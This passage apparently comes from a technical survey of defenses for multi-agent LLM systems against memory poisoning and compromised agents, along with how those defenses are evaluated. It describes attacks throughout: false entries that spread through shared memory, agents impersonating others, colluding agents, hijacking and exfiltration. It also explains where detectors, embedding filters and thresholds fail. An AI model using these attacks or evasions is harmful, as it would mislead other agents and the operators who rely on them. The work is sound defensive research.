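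Each test used only one kind of attack, so the results cannot separate the effect of the attack from that of the task. MAPLE-Guard also assumes its own records of where entries came from are correct. In the CommonsenseQA tests, the researchers set some of these records using their knowledge of which agents were attackers, which an operator would not have. In most tests, the attackers did not know about the defense. The benefit was small in large groups. RDA@3 fell from 26.5 to 23.2 percent with 30 agents and from 24.3 to 21.8 percent with 50.

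### Comparing entries with each other

A-MemGuard looks for entries that disagree with related ones instead of scoring their source. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the system has the model reason separately from each retrieved entry and drops any entry that leads to different reasoning from the rest. For example, if two entries about refunds lead the agent to ask a manager and a third does not, the third would stand out. The system then saves a lesson about the mistake for later tasks. If that lesson is wrong, it could itself become a lasting false entry.

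A-MemGuard needs several related entries to compare, most of them honest. An adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check when there is only one entry. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works when there are few false entries but fails once they form the consensus. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, add that it does not suit memories that store plain facts, such as a colleague's email address, because these contain no reasoning to compare.

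Another option is to let the agents judge conflicting memory entries themselves. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, tested five memory mechanisms in groups of debating agents. Only one, which showed agents all the conflicting entries in ranked order instead of a single winner, met the targets they had set in advance. It cut successful attacks from 22 to 7 out of 122 poisoned items and raised the F1 score of the answers by 0.34, with no extra overhead. This mechanism can help only if the memory contains an honest entry that contradicts the false one. It may also help less when an agent has to act immediately, without a debate.

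### Limiting who can read and write

Access rules limit which agents a false entry can reach, without checking whether the entry is true. *AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives every agent and every piece of information a security level. Agents may read only information at or below their own level and may send messages only to agents at the same level or lower. In the shop, the support agent reads email from strangers, so a designer could give it a low level to stop it from passing rules to the refund agent. But the refund agent would then also lose the support agent's honest reports, and a compromised agent at the highest level could still send messages to every other agent.

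AgentSafe protects each agent's own memory rather than a common store. It puts messages that fail its checks into a separate "junk" memory, and a language model regularly looks for false information that slipped through. In groups of seven agents with one attacker, AgentSafe prevented 44 to 89 percent of attacks after 50 turns, depending on the attack and the data, compared with 14 to 55 percent without it. At that point, only three of the eight combinations of attack and data reached the success rate of over 80 percent given in the abstract. AgentSafe was weakest against attackers that pretended to be another agent, preventing about 45 percent of these attacks.

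In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, an adapted version of AgentSafe reduced RDA@3 for the Gemma group on LongMemEval only from 67.8 to 66.6 percent. This version had no access to the records of where entries came from, so the result may understate how well the original works.

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested access rules on MemClaw, a commercial memory service from the company where several of them work. An entry may be visible to one agent, to a team or to the whole organization. In a test with 24 agent identities in four teams, an agent could read another team's entry if it had the entry's ID, because the service checked only whether the agent and the entry belonged to the same organization. The company fixed this the next day, and all 36 such attempts failed in a new test. Because a running service can fail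 to enforce its written rules, operators should test every route by which an agent can reach an entry.

When two entries in MemClaw contradict each other, the newer one replaces the older one. This worked in all 90 cases in which the service had accepted both entries. The rule suits updates such as a customer's change of address, but it would also let a false entry replace a true one if the agent writing it had permission. The study did not include a poisoning attack.

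### Where to set the threshold

Most of these defenses calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. A strict threshold rejects honest entries, which leaves the agents with little to remember, and a lax one lets subtle false entries through. AgentSafe requires a message to pass every check on a list, so adding checks makes it stricter. If an honest message passes each check 95 percent of the time and the checks are independent, only 36 percent of honest messages pass all of 20 checks.

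Adjusting the threshold helps only if the scores separate honest entries from false ones. Sunil and colleagues had a language model help to score how far each new entry could be trusted, from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o-mini, none of the 23 candidates scored above 0.4, and the filter rejected them all, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and the same threshold, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of which were attacks. No threshold could have separated these attacks from the honest entries accepted with them, because all 82 scored 1.0.

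A filter can be too strict and too lax at once. One filter that Gao and colleagues tested blocked text to which a language model assigned a low probability. It lowered accuracy from 94 to 61 percent when there was no attack, and attacks still succeeded 59 percent of the time.

A developer should score a sample of known honest and known false entries before choosing a threshold. It also makes sense to use different thresholds at different stages, as MAPLE-Guard does, because a mistake in shared memory affects more agents than one in private memory. Torres and colleagues built their defense, AM-Sentry, so that developers can compare settings. It has three levels of strictness for saving entries and an optional screen at retrieval, which gives six versions.

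### Which tests involved several agents

Much of the evidence about poisoned memory comes from single agents.

| Study | Agents in the tests | Memory | Poisoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | One | Private | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | One | Private, with messages from other agents as one source | Yes |
| Sunil and colleagues | One | Shared by the agent's users | Yes |
| Torres and colleagues | One | Private | Yes |
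| Khan and colleagues | Several, in a debate | Shared | Yes |
| Mao and colleagues | 4 to 10 | Private, with access levels | Yes |
| Xiong and colleagues | 8, with further tests of 30 and 50 | Private and shared | Yes |
| Margalit and colleagues | 24 identities run by a test program | Shared | No |

The single-agent results probably also apply to the first step, in which a false entry gets into memory. They provide little evidence about how far the entry then spreads, which depends on which agents search for the same subject and whether they write new entries about it.

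### What rollback needs

Undoing a false entry, like repairing the shared plan in the earlier example of buying parts, depends on records from before the attack. A shared memory has to record each entry's lineage, meaning the earlier entries it draws on, so that the operator can find everything agents derived from the false one. Without these records, a summary of a false entry looks the same as an honest summary, because a model wrote both in the normal way. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory that links each entry an agent writes to the entries it draws on and protects the trust labels with cryptography.

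Storing lineage appears to be practical. In tests by Margalit and colleagues, MemClaw traced all 50 chains of four entries back to their origin and identified the right writer each time, taking about 0.3 seconds per step. But the test program supplied the links between entries. In a working group, the software that loads entries into an agent's prompt would have to record these links, since an agent may not know which entry influenced it. Recording everything an agent read would soon link much of the store to any false entry. MemLineage gives each parent entry a weight, which could help an operator start with the entries most likely to be affected.

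The operator can then revoke the false entry and anything derived from it, so that no agent retrieves them during the repair. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Zep Agent Skills that does this for stored procedures. If someone deletes a record that a procedure depends on, the system removes the procedure from search until someone repairs it. Agents that load their memory at the start of a session, as HERMES does, would also have to start a new session.

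Some entries derived from a corrupted one contain information worth keeping. In the shop, the refund agent's note from Thursday records a real payment, which is needed for the accounts. The operator should keep the record of the payment and remove the suggestion that large refunds need no approval.

The correct rule also has to get back into the memory, and a duplicate filter can block it. In the MemClaw tests, such a filter rejected 206 of 400 entries before the service could check them for contradictions, partly because contradictory statements can have almost the same wording. For example, "Refunds above €500 need approval" and "Refunds above €500 need no approval" differ by one word.

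Finally, the operator has to repeat the task that went wrong to check that the repair worked. Gao and colleagues ran a similar check by withholding the poisoned entries and asking the same questions again. This corrected 96 percent of the answers that had followed the attacker because of a single harmful entry, 89 percent of those caused by a combination of entries, and 92 percent of those caused by an entry that a task had triggered. For a triggered entry, the check must include the trigger. If the entry affects only month-end reports, an ordinary question would get a normal answer even if the entry were still there. In the shop, the operator should ask the refund agent to handle another €900 request in a test account and check whether it follows the official policy.

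## Which defenses carry over from multi-agent reinforcement learning

Researchers were protecting groups of agents against false messages before agents ran on language models. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents train together and earn rewards for good results. Each learns a policy, a rule that turns its observations and the messages it receives into an action. The agents might be simulated drones, or distributors that restock goods. Their messages are usually short lists of numbers in a fixed format, such as a position or a sensor reading, and each agent knows how many senders it has. Under these conditions, researchers can prove that some defenses work. Several of the proofs also hold for language-model agents that exchange numbers or choose from a fixed list of answers, but they mostly fail for free text.

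### Voting over subsets of messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces the ablated message ensemble. This method trains a policy that uses the agent's own observations and a small number $k$ of randomly chosen messages. In use, the agent runs the policy on every possible subset of $k$ messages and takes the most common action, or the median if actions are numbers. An attacker who controls a few messages can affect only the subsets that contain them.

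For medians, the guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be clean, meaning free of bad messages. If an agent receives $n$ messages and $C$ of them are bad, the condition is

$$\binom{n-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

The next table applies this to nine messages, two of them bad.

| Messages per subset | Subsets | Clean subsets | More than half clean? | Votes the winning action needs |
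|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | Yes | 16 |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | No | 50 |

The last column gives the condition for votes. If an action gets more votes than there are spoiled subsets, at least one clean subset must have voted for it. With pairs, the 21 clean subsets can supply the necessary 16 votes even if five of them disagree. With triples, there are too few clean subsets to supply the necessary 50. Small subsets are therefore safer, but they give the agent less information, and Sun and colleagues found that larger ones earned more reward when there was no attack.

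One test of the defense used nine agents that searched for food, and another used ten distributors that managed stock for 300 buyers. With one or two bad senders, the defended agents' reward stayed close to normal, even when the attacker had learned which messages did the most harm. Agents without the defense sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

The proof holds however the attacker changes the bad messages, so it does not matter that a single word can reverse a message's meaning. This makes the method a good candidate for text. A language model also needs no special training to answer from two messages instead of nine. However, the method needs answers that software can count. Software can count how many of 36 replies chose option B, but not how many of 36 paragraphs recommend the same plan. Another model could group the paragraphs, but the proof would not cover its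 mistakes.

The number of model calls is also a problem. Nine messages form 36 pairs, and a trained MARL policy is usually a small network, so running it once for each pair takes little compute. If ten language-model agents each read nine messages in each of three rounds, running the model once for each pair takes 1,080 calls instead of 30. An agent can use a random sample of the pairs, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability.

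Separate groups require fewer model calls than overlapping subsets. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) splits the passages that a language model retrieves from documents into separate groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers. Nine messages would make four pairs and one single message. Two bad messages can spoil at most two of these five groups, so five calls are enough, but the guarantee holds only if all three clean groups agree. The paper calls combining text answers securely its main challenge. *SMSR* (2026) adapts the same kind of argument to entries that an agent retrieves from memory. Both methods protect text that a model looks up, and applying them to messages between agents would be a further step.

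Even where the guarantee holds, it has two limits. It ensures only that the agent could have chosen the same action from clean messages, which may be mistaken. It also protects each agent separately, which is a problem when agents have to act together. *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested the ensemble in games that require several agents to act at the same time. In one game with three honest agents and one attacker, the group kept only 6 percent of its normal performance. Mao and colleagues suspect that the honest agents made different choices because more than one action could win the majority.

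### Medians and trimmed means

The median of a set of numbers lies within the range of the honest ones if more than half are honest. A trimmed mean drops the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values and averages the rest. If at most $F$ values are bad, any bad value that remains must lie between honest ones. Both rules also work for prices or dates that language models estimate, since the proofs don't depend on where the numbers come from. DecentLLMs, described earlier, uses a kind of median to combine evaluators' scores, and Self-Anchored Consensus adapts trimming by having each agent drop the neighbors it rates lowest.

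A middle value is not always a sensible choice, even for numbers. Sun and colleagues point out that if honest messages suggest driving at 40 or 50 miles per hour, 45 is also safe, but if half of the honest messages suggest passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the middle course hits it. Text has no middle value, so nothing is halfway between "approve the loan" and "ask for more documents".

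One way around this is to choose the most central of the existing answers. Wang and colleagues propose SecMAS, an aggregation rule for groups with a manager, which converts each answer into an embedding. With $m$ answers, of which at most $f$ are bad, it scores each answer by summing its cosine similarities to the $m-f-2$ answers most like it, then selects the answer with the highest score. With ten answers and two bad ones, each answer is scored on its six closest neighbors. Two attackers can support each other, but to score highly, each still needs five honest answers that resemble its own.

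Wang and colleagues prove a bound for this rule. If every honest answer has a similarity above $1-\epsilon$ to the correct one, the chosen answer has a similarity to the correct one above

$$1-\left(1+2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}}\right)^{2}\epsilon$$

For ten answers and two attackers, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is about 10. If the honest answers all have a similarity of at least 0.99, the chosen answer is guaranteed a similarity of at least 0.90. If the honest answers' minimum similarity is 0.95, the guarantee falls to 0.49, which a wrong answer on the same subject could easily reach. Even an answer with high similarity may be false, because the embeddings of contradictory statements may be very close.

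SecMAS did much better in tests than this bound suggests. Wang and colleagues tested a group of ten agents, two of them compromised, on 500 tasks from education, finance, healthcare, law and news. SecMAS kept the attack success rate near zero for every attack, including attacks designed with knowledge of the rule, while the rate under other rules reached 100 percent. However, Wang and colleagues gave SecMAS the correct number of attackers, and the targeted attacks aimed at answers that differed substantially from the truth.

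This defense would probably have more trouble with subtler falsehoods. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue that such defenses need a clear gap between the embeddings of honest and malicious messages, and that attackers can write messages that close this gap. They found that giving less weight to messages with low confidence scores made groups more robust, but that these scores became less useful in later rounds.

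### Detecting and rebuilding messages

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021), Xue, Qiu and colleagues place a filter between senders and receivers. A detector estimates how likely each message is to be malicious. For suspicious messages, a second network, the reconstructor, estimates what the sender would have sent without the attack. The researchers train the filter on simulated attacks, so they know which messages are malicious and what the original messages were. The reconstructor also trains on honest messages, which it learns to leave unchanged, so a false alarm does little harm.

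In a simple traffic simulation, an attack lowered the agents' success rate from 99.9 to 87.2 percent, and the filter raised it back to 96.4 percent. Both parts of the filter were necessary. Performance stayed poor when Xue and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with random messages, and when they chose at random which messages to reconstruct.

The filter was much less effective against an attacker that could adjust to it. When Xue and colleagues kept the filter fixed and retrained the attacker, the team's score fell by about 30 percent in one version of a hunting game and 20 percent in another. They then trained the filter against a growing collection of attackers. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the expected score by 2.5 percent in the first version and 11 percent in the second.

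Learned detection carries over to language-model agents, as G-Safeguard and its successors show, but in both settings it depends on having seen similar attacks in training. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) trains a reliability estimator on labelled messages, some of them random or adversarial. When Mao and colleagues tested this defense against newly trained attackers, groups kept between 6 and 65 percent of their normal performance, depending on the game. G-Safeguard showed a similar weakness against memory attacks when it had been trained only on injected prompts. Credibility scores don't need examples of attacks, but they require evidence of which agents were right.

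Reconstruction is harder to transfer. In the tests by Xue and colleagues, attackers added numbers to the honest message or blended the two, and their training penalized large changes. Part of the original message therefore remained for the reconstructor to build on. An attacker who writes text can replace the whole message, and a rewriting model then has to supply the truth itself. This was possible in the tests by Luo and colleagues, where all the agents answered the same multiple-choice question, but the model could not recover a figure that only the compromised agent had seen.

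### Training agents against an attacker

Adversarial training exposes agents to attacks while they learn. It offers no guarantee in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and its record there is poor. Sun and colleagues trained agents alongside two learned attackers, but the agents resisted later attacks no better than agents without such training. Mao and colleagues alternated between training agents and training attackers over several rounds. A newly trained attacker then reduced the agents' performance to at most 20 percent of normal.

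Adversarial training has worked better for language models, though against a different kind of attack. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains attackers to write prompts meant to draw out harmful content, while training agents to resist them and still solve mathematics problems. The attackers first learn from about 4,000 examples, so that the agents face serious attacks from the start. An agent's reward depends on both its own reply and the group's final output. Otherwise, an agent that wrote something harmful would still earn a full reward whenever the others kept the harmful text out of the final output.

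The tests used groups of three agents and three kinds of attack: giving one agent a malicious character, inserting harmful text into messages, and inserting it into the user's request. The table gives the average percentages over seven tests for each layout. ASR here is the share of cases in which the group's final output was harmful. Contagion is the share of agents that did something unsafe at any point.

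| Agents | ASR, chain | ASR, tree | ASR, complete graph | Contagion, complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no defense | 18.5 | 28.4 | 30.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with the Inspector | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with AdvEvo-MARL | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no defense | 2.8 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

AdvEvo-MARL reduced the attack success rate more than the Inspector, the extra agent that checks every message, and it adds no model calls after training. It was less successful at stopping contagion. In one test with the smaller 3B model, half of the agents did something unsafe, although Pan and colleagues write that their models "strive to retain" a rate below 35 percent. An agent with access to tools could do harm when it acts unsafely, even if the group's final output is harmless.

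Undefended GPT-4o-mini did about as well as the trained agents in chains and trees, and much better in complete graphs. Much of the benefit may therefore come from teaching small models to refuse harmful requests, which larger commercial models have already learned to do. Compared with training against a fixed set of attacks, training against attackers that kept improving lowered the attack success rate by 12 percent when one agent had a malicious character, but only marginally for the other two attacks. The tests did not measure whether the agents could resist a plausible wrong answer, which contains no harmful request to refuse. This defense also requires a developer who can train the models.

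The training lowered the 3B agents' accuracy on mathematics, science and programming tests by at most 3 percent, and it improved the 7B agents' accuracy on all of them.

### Adding random noise

Randomized smoothing runs a model many times on slightly altered copies of an input and combines the results. If the results rarely change, an attacker's small change to the input cannot alter the decision. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to ten GPT-3.5 agents in a ring. Each agent held a number between 0 and 1, and the group had to agree on one value.

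In this method, an agent asks each neighbor for its number several times, adding slight noise to the input each time. It then computes its own new number several times, again with noise, and takes a trimmed mean of the results. To save calls, it starts with a few samples and takes more only if they vary widely. False messages moved the honest agents' final numbers by an average of 0.125 without the defense and 0.013 with it. In a simulation of ten drones, the defense also kept the formation close to its normal shape.

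The guarantee says that the agent's most likely decision stays the same if the total change to its inputs is smaller than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely decisions, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the limit is about 0.13. A compromised neighbor whose true number is 0.2 can report 0.9, which is far outside it.

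The proof also doesn't match the method, because it concerns the most likely decision, while the agents use an average. If 60 percent of an agent's results are 0.1 and 40 percent are 0.9, the most likely result is 0.1 but the average is 0.42. Asking a neighbor several times helps against random errors, but a neighbor that lies deliberately can repeat the same number. The experiment is therefore better evidence for averaging repeated answers than for the guarantee.

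For text, the guarantee loses most of its meaning because the size of a change is a poor measure of its effect. Deleting the word "not" reverses a sentence, while a complete rewording may leave the meaning intact. *SmoothLLM* (2023) randomly changes prompts to protect single models against requests designed to get around their safety training. This can work if such a request depends on exact wording. A false claim in plain language would still be understood with a few letters changed, so random changes offer little protection against a persuasive agent.

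### Acting only if enough agents join in

The classical Byzantine generals problem requires all honest members to make the same decision. Mao and colleagues study a weaker version, the imperfect Byzantine generals problem, in which a task needs at least $k$ agents. Either $k$ or more willing honest agents must act or none at all. For example, a payment might require three agents to approve it at the same time. Their protocol uses messages of one bit, yes or no, and assumes at most $t$ attackers:

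1. A randomizer that all agents trust secretly picks the number of rounds.
2. Every agent tells the others whether it is willing to act.
3. In each round, a willing agent stays willing only if it counts at least $k+t$ yes messages, including its own.
4. When the rounds are over, an agent that is still willing acts if it counts at least $k$.

Suppose a task needs three agents, and the group has one attacker and exactly three willing honest agents. The attacker says yes to two of them and no to the third. The two count four yes messages and stay willing, but the third counts only three and gives up. In the next round, the remaining two can count at most three, so they give up too. The attacker succeeds only if the rounds happen to end while exactly two agents are willing, because the final step requires just three yes messages.

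The attacker doesn't know how many rounds there will be. Mao and colleagues prove that the chance of failure is at most the probability of the most likely number of rounds. If every number from 1 to 20 is equally likely, the chance of failure is at most 5 percent.

In seven of eight games, agents that used the protocol kept at least 96 percent of their normal performance against attackers trained to do as much harm as possible. In the eighth, a battle in which waiting for a partner was dangerous, they kept 52 percent. These agents were trained policies, but Mao and colleagues suggest that language-model agents could follow the protocol from simple instructions. They count any agent that fails to do so as an attacker. As with other agreement rules, it would be safer to have ordinary software send and count the bits.

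With such software, the proof should also hold for language-model agents, because it depends only on the number of yes messages. Like other guarantees of agreement, it does not ensure that the action is right.

### When honest senders become unreliable

All these guarantees hold only if the number of bad senders is limited. In the main tests by Sun and colleagues, that number could stay constant because honest agents followed fixed rules for sharing what they observed. An agent misled by a false message might move in the wrong direction, but it still sent true readings in the next step. Language-model agents usually send their conclusions, so a misled agent passes the false claim on.

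One infected agent can be enough to break a guarantee. In the example with nine messages, a third bad message reduces the number of clean pairs from 21 to 15 out of 36. The other 21 pairs are spoiled, so a winning answer needs 22 votes, more than the clean pairs can provide. The agent could tolerate up to four bad messages out of nine by reading one message at a time, but it could then no longer compare two reports. If most senders are bad, the agent has to judge the messages by their content, as A-Trust does.

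A designer could reduce this problem by applying the vote only to the agents' first answers, which they write before reading anyone else's. The designer could also have agents send the evidence they found instead of their conclusions. Both ideas copy the multi-agent reinforcement learning setting, where messages mostly report observations.

These methods, like ordinary votes, are weaker when honest agents make the same mistakes, for example because they run on the same model. If seven honest senders have all read the same outdated web page, their messages still count as clean in the proofs.

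### Verdict on each idea

Where the verdict differs between free text and numbers or fixed choices, the table lists them separately. Moving detection, reconstruction and adversarial training to language-model agents loses no guarantees, because they had none in MARL.

| Idea | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Voting over message subsets, fixed list of answers | Carries over if the number of bad messages is limited | **Argument alone**, though similar methods exist for retrieved passages and memory entries |
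| Voting over message subsets, free text | Carries over without its guarantee | **Argument alone** |
| Medians and trimmed means of numbers | Carries over | The proofs apply to any numbers. Hu and colleagues used a trimmed mean as part of a defense for GPT-3.5 agents |
| Choosing the most central text answer | Carries over without its guarantee of a value between honest ones | Tests by Wang and colleagues, whose new bound limits similarity rather than error |
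| Trimmed filtering of neighbors | Carries over without its guarantee of agreement | Tests of Self-Anchored Consensus by Lee and colleagues |
| Learned detection | Carries over, but is weaker against new attacks | Tests of G-Safeguard and later detectors |
| Rebuilding the original message | Does not carry over if the attacker replaces the whole text | **Argument alone**. Rewriting false sentences worked for Luo and colleagues where the model could find the answer itself |
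| Adversarial training | Carries over for harmful requests | Tests of AdvEvo-MARL by Pan and colleagues with three small agents |
| Smoothing of numbers | Carries over without its guarantee when lies can be large | Tests by Hu and colleagues |
| Smoothing of text messages | Does not carry over as a defense against false claims | **Argument alone** |
| Imperfect Byzantine generals protocol | Carries over for yes-or-no decisions if software counts the messages | **Argument alone**. The tests by Mao and colleagues used trained policies and simulated sensors |

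## How these defenses are tested

Most tests of these defenses follow the same design. The researchers take questions, usually multiple-choice, from a public collection such as MMLU or CommonsenseQA. They connect four to ten agents and instruct one to three of them to argue for a wrong answer. The agents exchange messages for about three rounds, and the researchers compare the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the defense.

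Tests with this design are easy to run, and a program can mark the answers. The design also makes results comparable, which is why Pan and colleagues reused the settings from earlier tests of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. But the tests that use it all have the same gaps. Every agent can answer the question alone, so the group loses little when a defense cuts one off. Nearly every run contains an attacker, and the attacker usually argues openly from the first round. Even the tests of MAPLE-Guard, which used more varied tasks, paired each task with only one kind of attack.

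### What 44 evaluations leave out

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of agent groups. Only 16 test a defense. In 42, the group's membership stays fixed during a run, and the other two let agents start a limited number of new agents under a single operator. These works therefore provide little evidence of how credibility weights or agreement rules would work in a group that strangers can join.

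Many of the works also don't show whether the group made an attack worse or merely had the same weakness as a single agent. In 21 works, the researchers tested attacks that they could also have tried on a single agent, but only six of those works included that comparison.

Some questions, such as whether agents collude, cannot be meaningfully tested on a single agent. For these, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the group and changing the relation under study, for instance by removing a link. Of 36 works on these questions, 12 included this kind of comparison.

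Twenty of the works recorded full traces of their runs, but only one of these reported an explicit graph of the dependencies between events. A trace can show that one agent received a false claim and that another later used a tool, without showing whether the first event led to the second. To find that out, a researcher would have to replay the run with one step changed or removed. Without such tests, it is hard to know where in the group a defense should act.

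### One set of transcripts, several success rates

Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate (ASR), but they differ in what they count. For example, suppose a group of seven agents, one of them an attacker, answers ten questions over three rounds and then takes a majority vote that includes the attacker.

- In four runs, the attacker persuades three honest agents, which repeat its answer in rounds two and three. The attacker's answer wins the vote four to three.
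- In three runs, it persuades one honest agent, in the last round only.
- In three runs, it persuades nobody.

Now suppose a defense protects one of the three persuaded agents in each of the first four runs and changes nothing else.

| What the ASR counts | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the attacker's answer wins | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Honest agents that end with the attacker's answer | 15 of 60 (25%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |
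| All agents that do so, including the attacker | 25 of 70 (36%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
| Honest agents' messages that repeat the attacker's answer | 27 of 180 (15%) | 19 of 180 (11%) |
| Runs in which at least one honest agent ends up misled | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

The defense looks perfect by the first measure but useless by the last. The first measure is the right one if the group only has to answer a question, but the last matters more if any single agent can send money.

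Published definitions differ in similar ways. Two of the definitions in the next table come from *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which are benchmarks, or standard sets of tests.

| Work | What counts as a case | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | An agent | It behaves maliciously or incorrectly |
| Abedini and colleagues | An honest agent that started with the right answer | It ends with a wrong one |
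| Zhang and colleagues | A question | The group's decision is the attacker's chosen answer |
| An and colleagues | A task | The final response fulfils the attacker's goal |
| Kavathekar and colleagues, collusion attacks | A task | The colluding agents all complete their malicious actions |

The last definition gives low rates. Kavathekar and colleagues found several cases where one colluding agent succeeded and its partner failed, which lowered the overall score. The successful agent may still have done damage.

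The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on whether partial harm counts as success. Hagag and colleagues recorded separately whether a group refused a harmful request, took some harmful action or finished the job. A group of GPT-4o agents arranged in a star, with four specialists, completed 17.5 percent of harmful programming tasks and took harmful action without finishing in another 25 percent. Its ASR is therefore 17.5 percent, or 42.5 percent if partial harm counts.

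Ordinary mistakes can count as successful attacks. *GAMMAF* (2026), a framework for comparing graph-based detectors, reports a measure called uASR alongside the attack success rate (ASR). According to *CatchBench* (2026), uASR includes wrong answers that no attacker caused. Yang and colleagues recommend putting the unit in the name, as in "per-run ASR", and defining the event being counted.

### How many alarms are right

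As with SAIGuard, a detector that looks accurate in tests may raise mostly false alarms where attacks are rare. Suppose a group has eight agents, one of them an attacker, and the detector flags 90 percent of attackers and 10 percent of honest agents. In an average run it flags 0.9 attackers and 0.7 honest agents, so the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 7\times 0.1}\approx 56\%$$

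Now suppose that only one run in 20 contains an attacker. Over 20 runs, the detector still flags 0.9 attackers on average, but it now examines 159 honest agents: seven in the run with the attacker and eight in each of the other 19. The share falls to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 159\times 0.1}\approx 5\%$$

The AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attackers are. If the detector's errors were independent, it would flag at least one honest agent in 57 percent of runs without an attacker.

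A false-alarm rate of 10 percent is realistic. SentinelNet wrongly flagged 8 to 13 percent of honest agents. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports that a frontier model flagged 6 to 13 percent of honest agents even after seeing labelled examples. Detectors that always flag three agents, as in the tests by Pan and colleagues, would do worse here, because they would raise 60 flags over the 20 runs and at most one would be correct.

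For half the alarms to be right when one run in 20 has an attacker, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.6 percent. A second check would raise the share of correct alarms to about a third if it had the same error rates and made its errors independently, and if the defender acted only when both checks raised an alarm. The defender would then miss 19 percent of attackers instead of 10. Two checks that read the same messages would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

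### Broader benchmarks

Four recent benchmarks try to improve on the usual experiment.

| Benchmark | What it varies | What it measures | Result for defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS, by Kavathekar and colleagues | Six attacks, five fields of work, ten models, five ways of organizing the group | Refusals, successful attacks and harmless tasks completed | The main experiments compare undefended groups |
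| ACIArena, by An and colleagues | 28 attacks, six existing agent systems, four kinds of task, three models | ASR, and accuracy with and without an attack | Existing defenses gave partial protection, often at a high cost |
| *GAMMAF* | Graph-based detectors in simulated debates | ASR, uASR and detection accuracy | A successful response to an attack may also save money |
| GAMBIT, by Le Mercier and colleagues | The attacker's strategy, and who looks for the attacker | The quality of a team's chess moves | Expelling a suspect worked better than warning the team |

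In TAMAS, four agents with different jobs work on tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law or news, using simulated tools. The 300 attacks include malicious user requests, poisoned tool outputs and compromised members. Kavathekar and colleagues found that safety depended heavily on the software framework. Llama 3.1 8B scored 14 to 32 out of 100 for safety in the three AutoGen arrangements and 77 to 91 in the two CrewAI ones. Whether a defense looks necessary could therefore depend on the framework used to test it.

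TAMAS also combines safety and performance on harmless tasks in a single score. The published values match the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, so a group that refuses everything would score zero.

The 300 cases include only 50 for each kind of attack. If five of 50 attacks succeed, the measured success rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 22 percent. If a defense reduced the number of successes from ten to five, the difference could be due to chance.

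GAMMAF, an open-source framework by Pablo Mateo-Torrejón and Alfonso Sánchez-Macián, lets researchers train and test detectors in the same environment. PulseAugur's AI-generated summary, *Researchers launch Gammaf, an open-source framework for benchmarking LLM multi-agent system security*, reports that effective remediation can protect a group and lower its operating costs. GAMMAF simulates debates, so it probably cannot show what happens when a defense cuts off the only agent with a certain skill. According to *CatchBench*, tests of graph-based detectors have concentrated on attacks and neglected non-malicious failures, such as an agent that relies on outdated data.

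### Existing defenses on unfamiliar systems

An and colleagues tested defenses on systems that developers had built for other purposes. Every test had one malicious agent or one tampered channel. The attacks aimed to make the group follow the attacker's instructions (hijacking), fail at its task (disruption), or reveal confidential data (exfiltration). The table gives percentages for programming tasks.

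| System and defense | Harmless tasks solved | ASR, hijacking | ASR, disruption | ASR, exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, none | 57.8 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 54.0 |
| AutoGen, Sandwich | 66.7 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| AutoGen, AGrail | 32.2 | 35.6 | 96.4 | 29.3 |
| AutoGen, G-Safeguard | 40.0 | 67.2 | 96.4 | 34.0 |
| AutoGen, ACI-Sentinel | 52.2 | 8.1 | 82.9 | 0.2 |
| MetaGPT, none | 57.8 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 60.4 |
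| MetaGPT, Sandwich | 51.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 71.6 |
| MetaGPT, AGrail | 6.7 | 11.7 | 96.9 | 19.8 |
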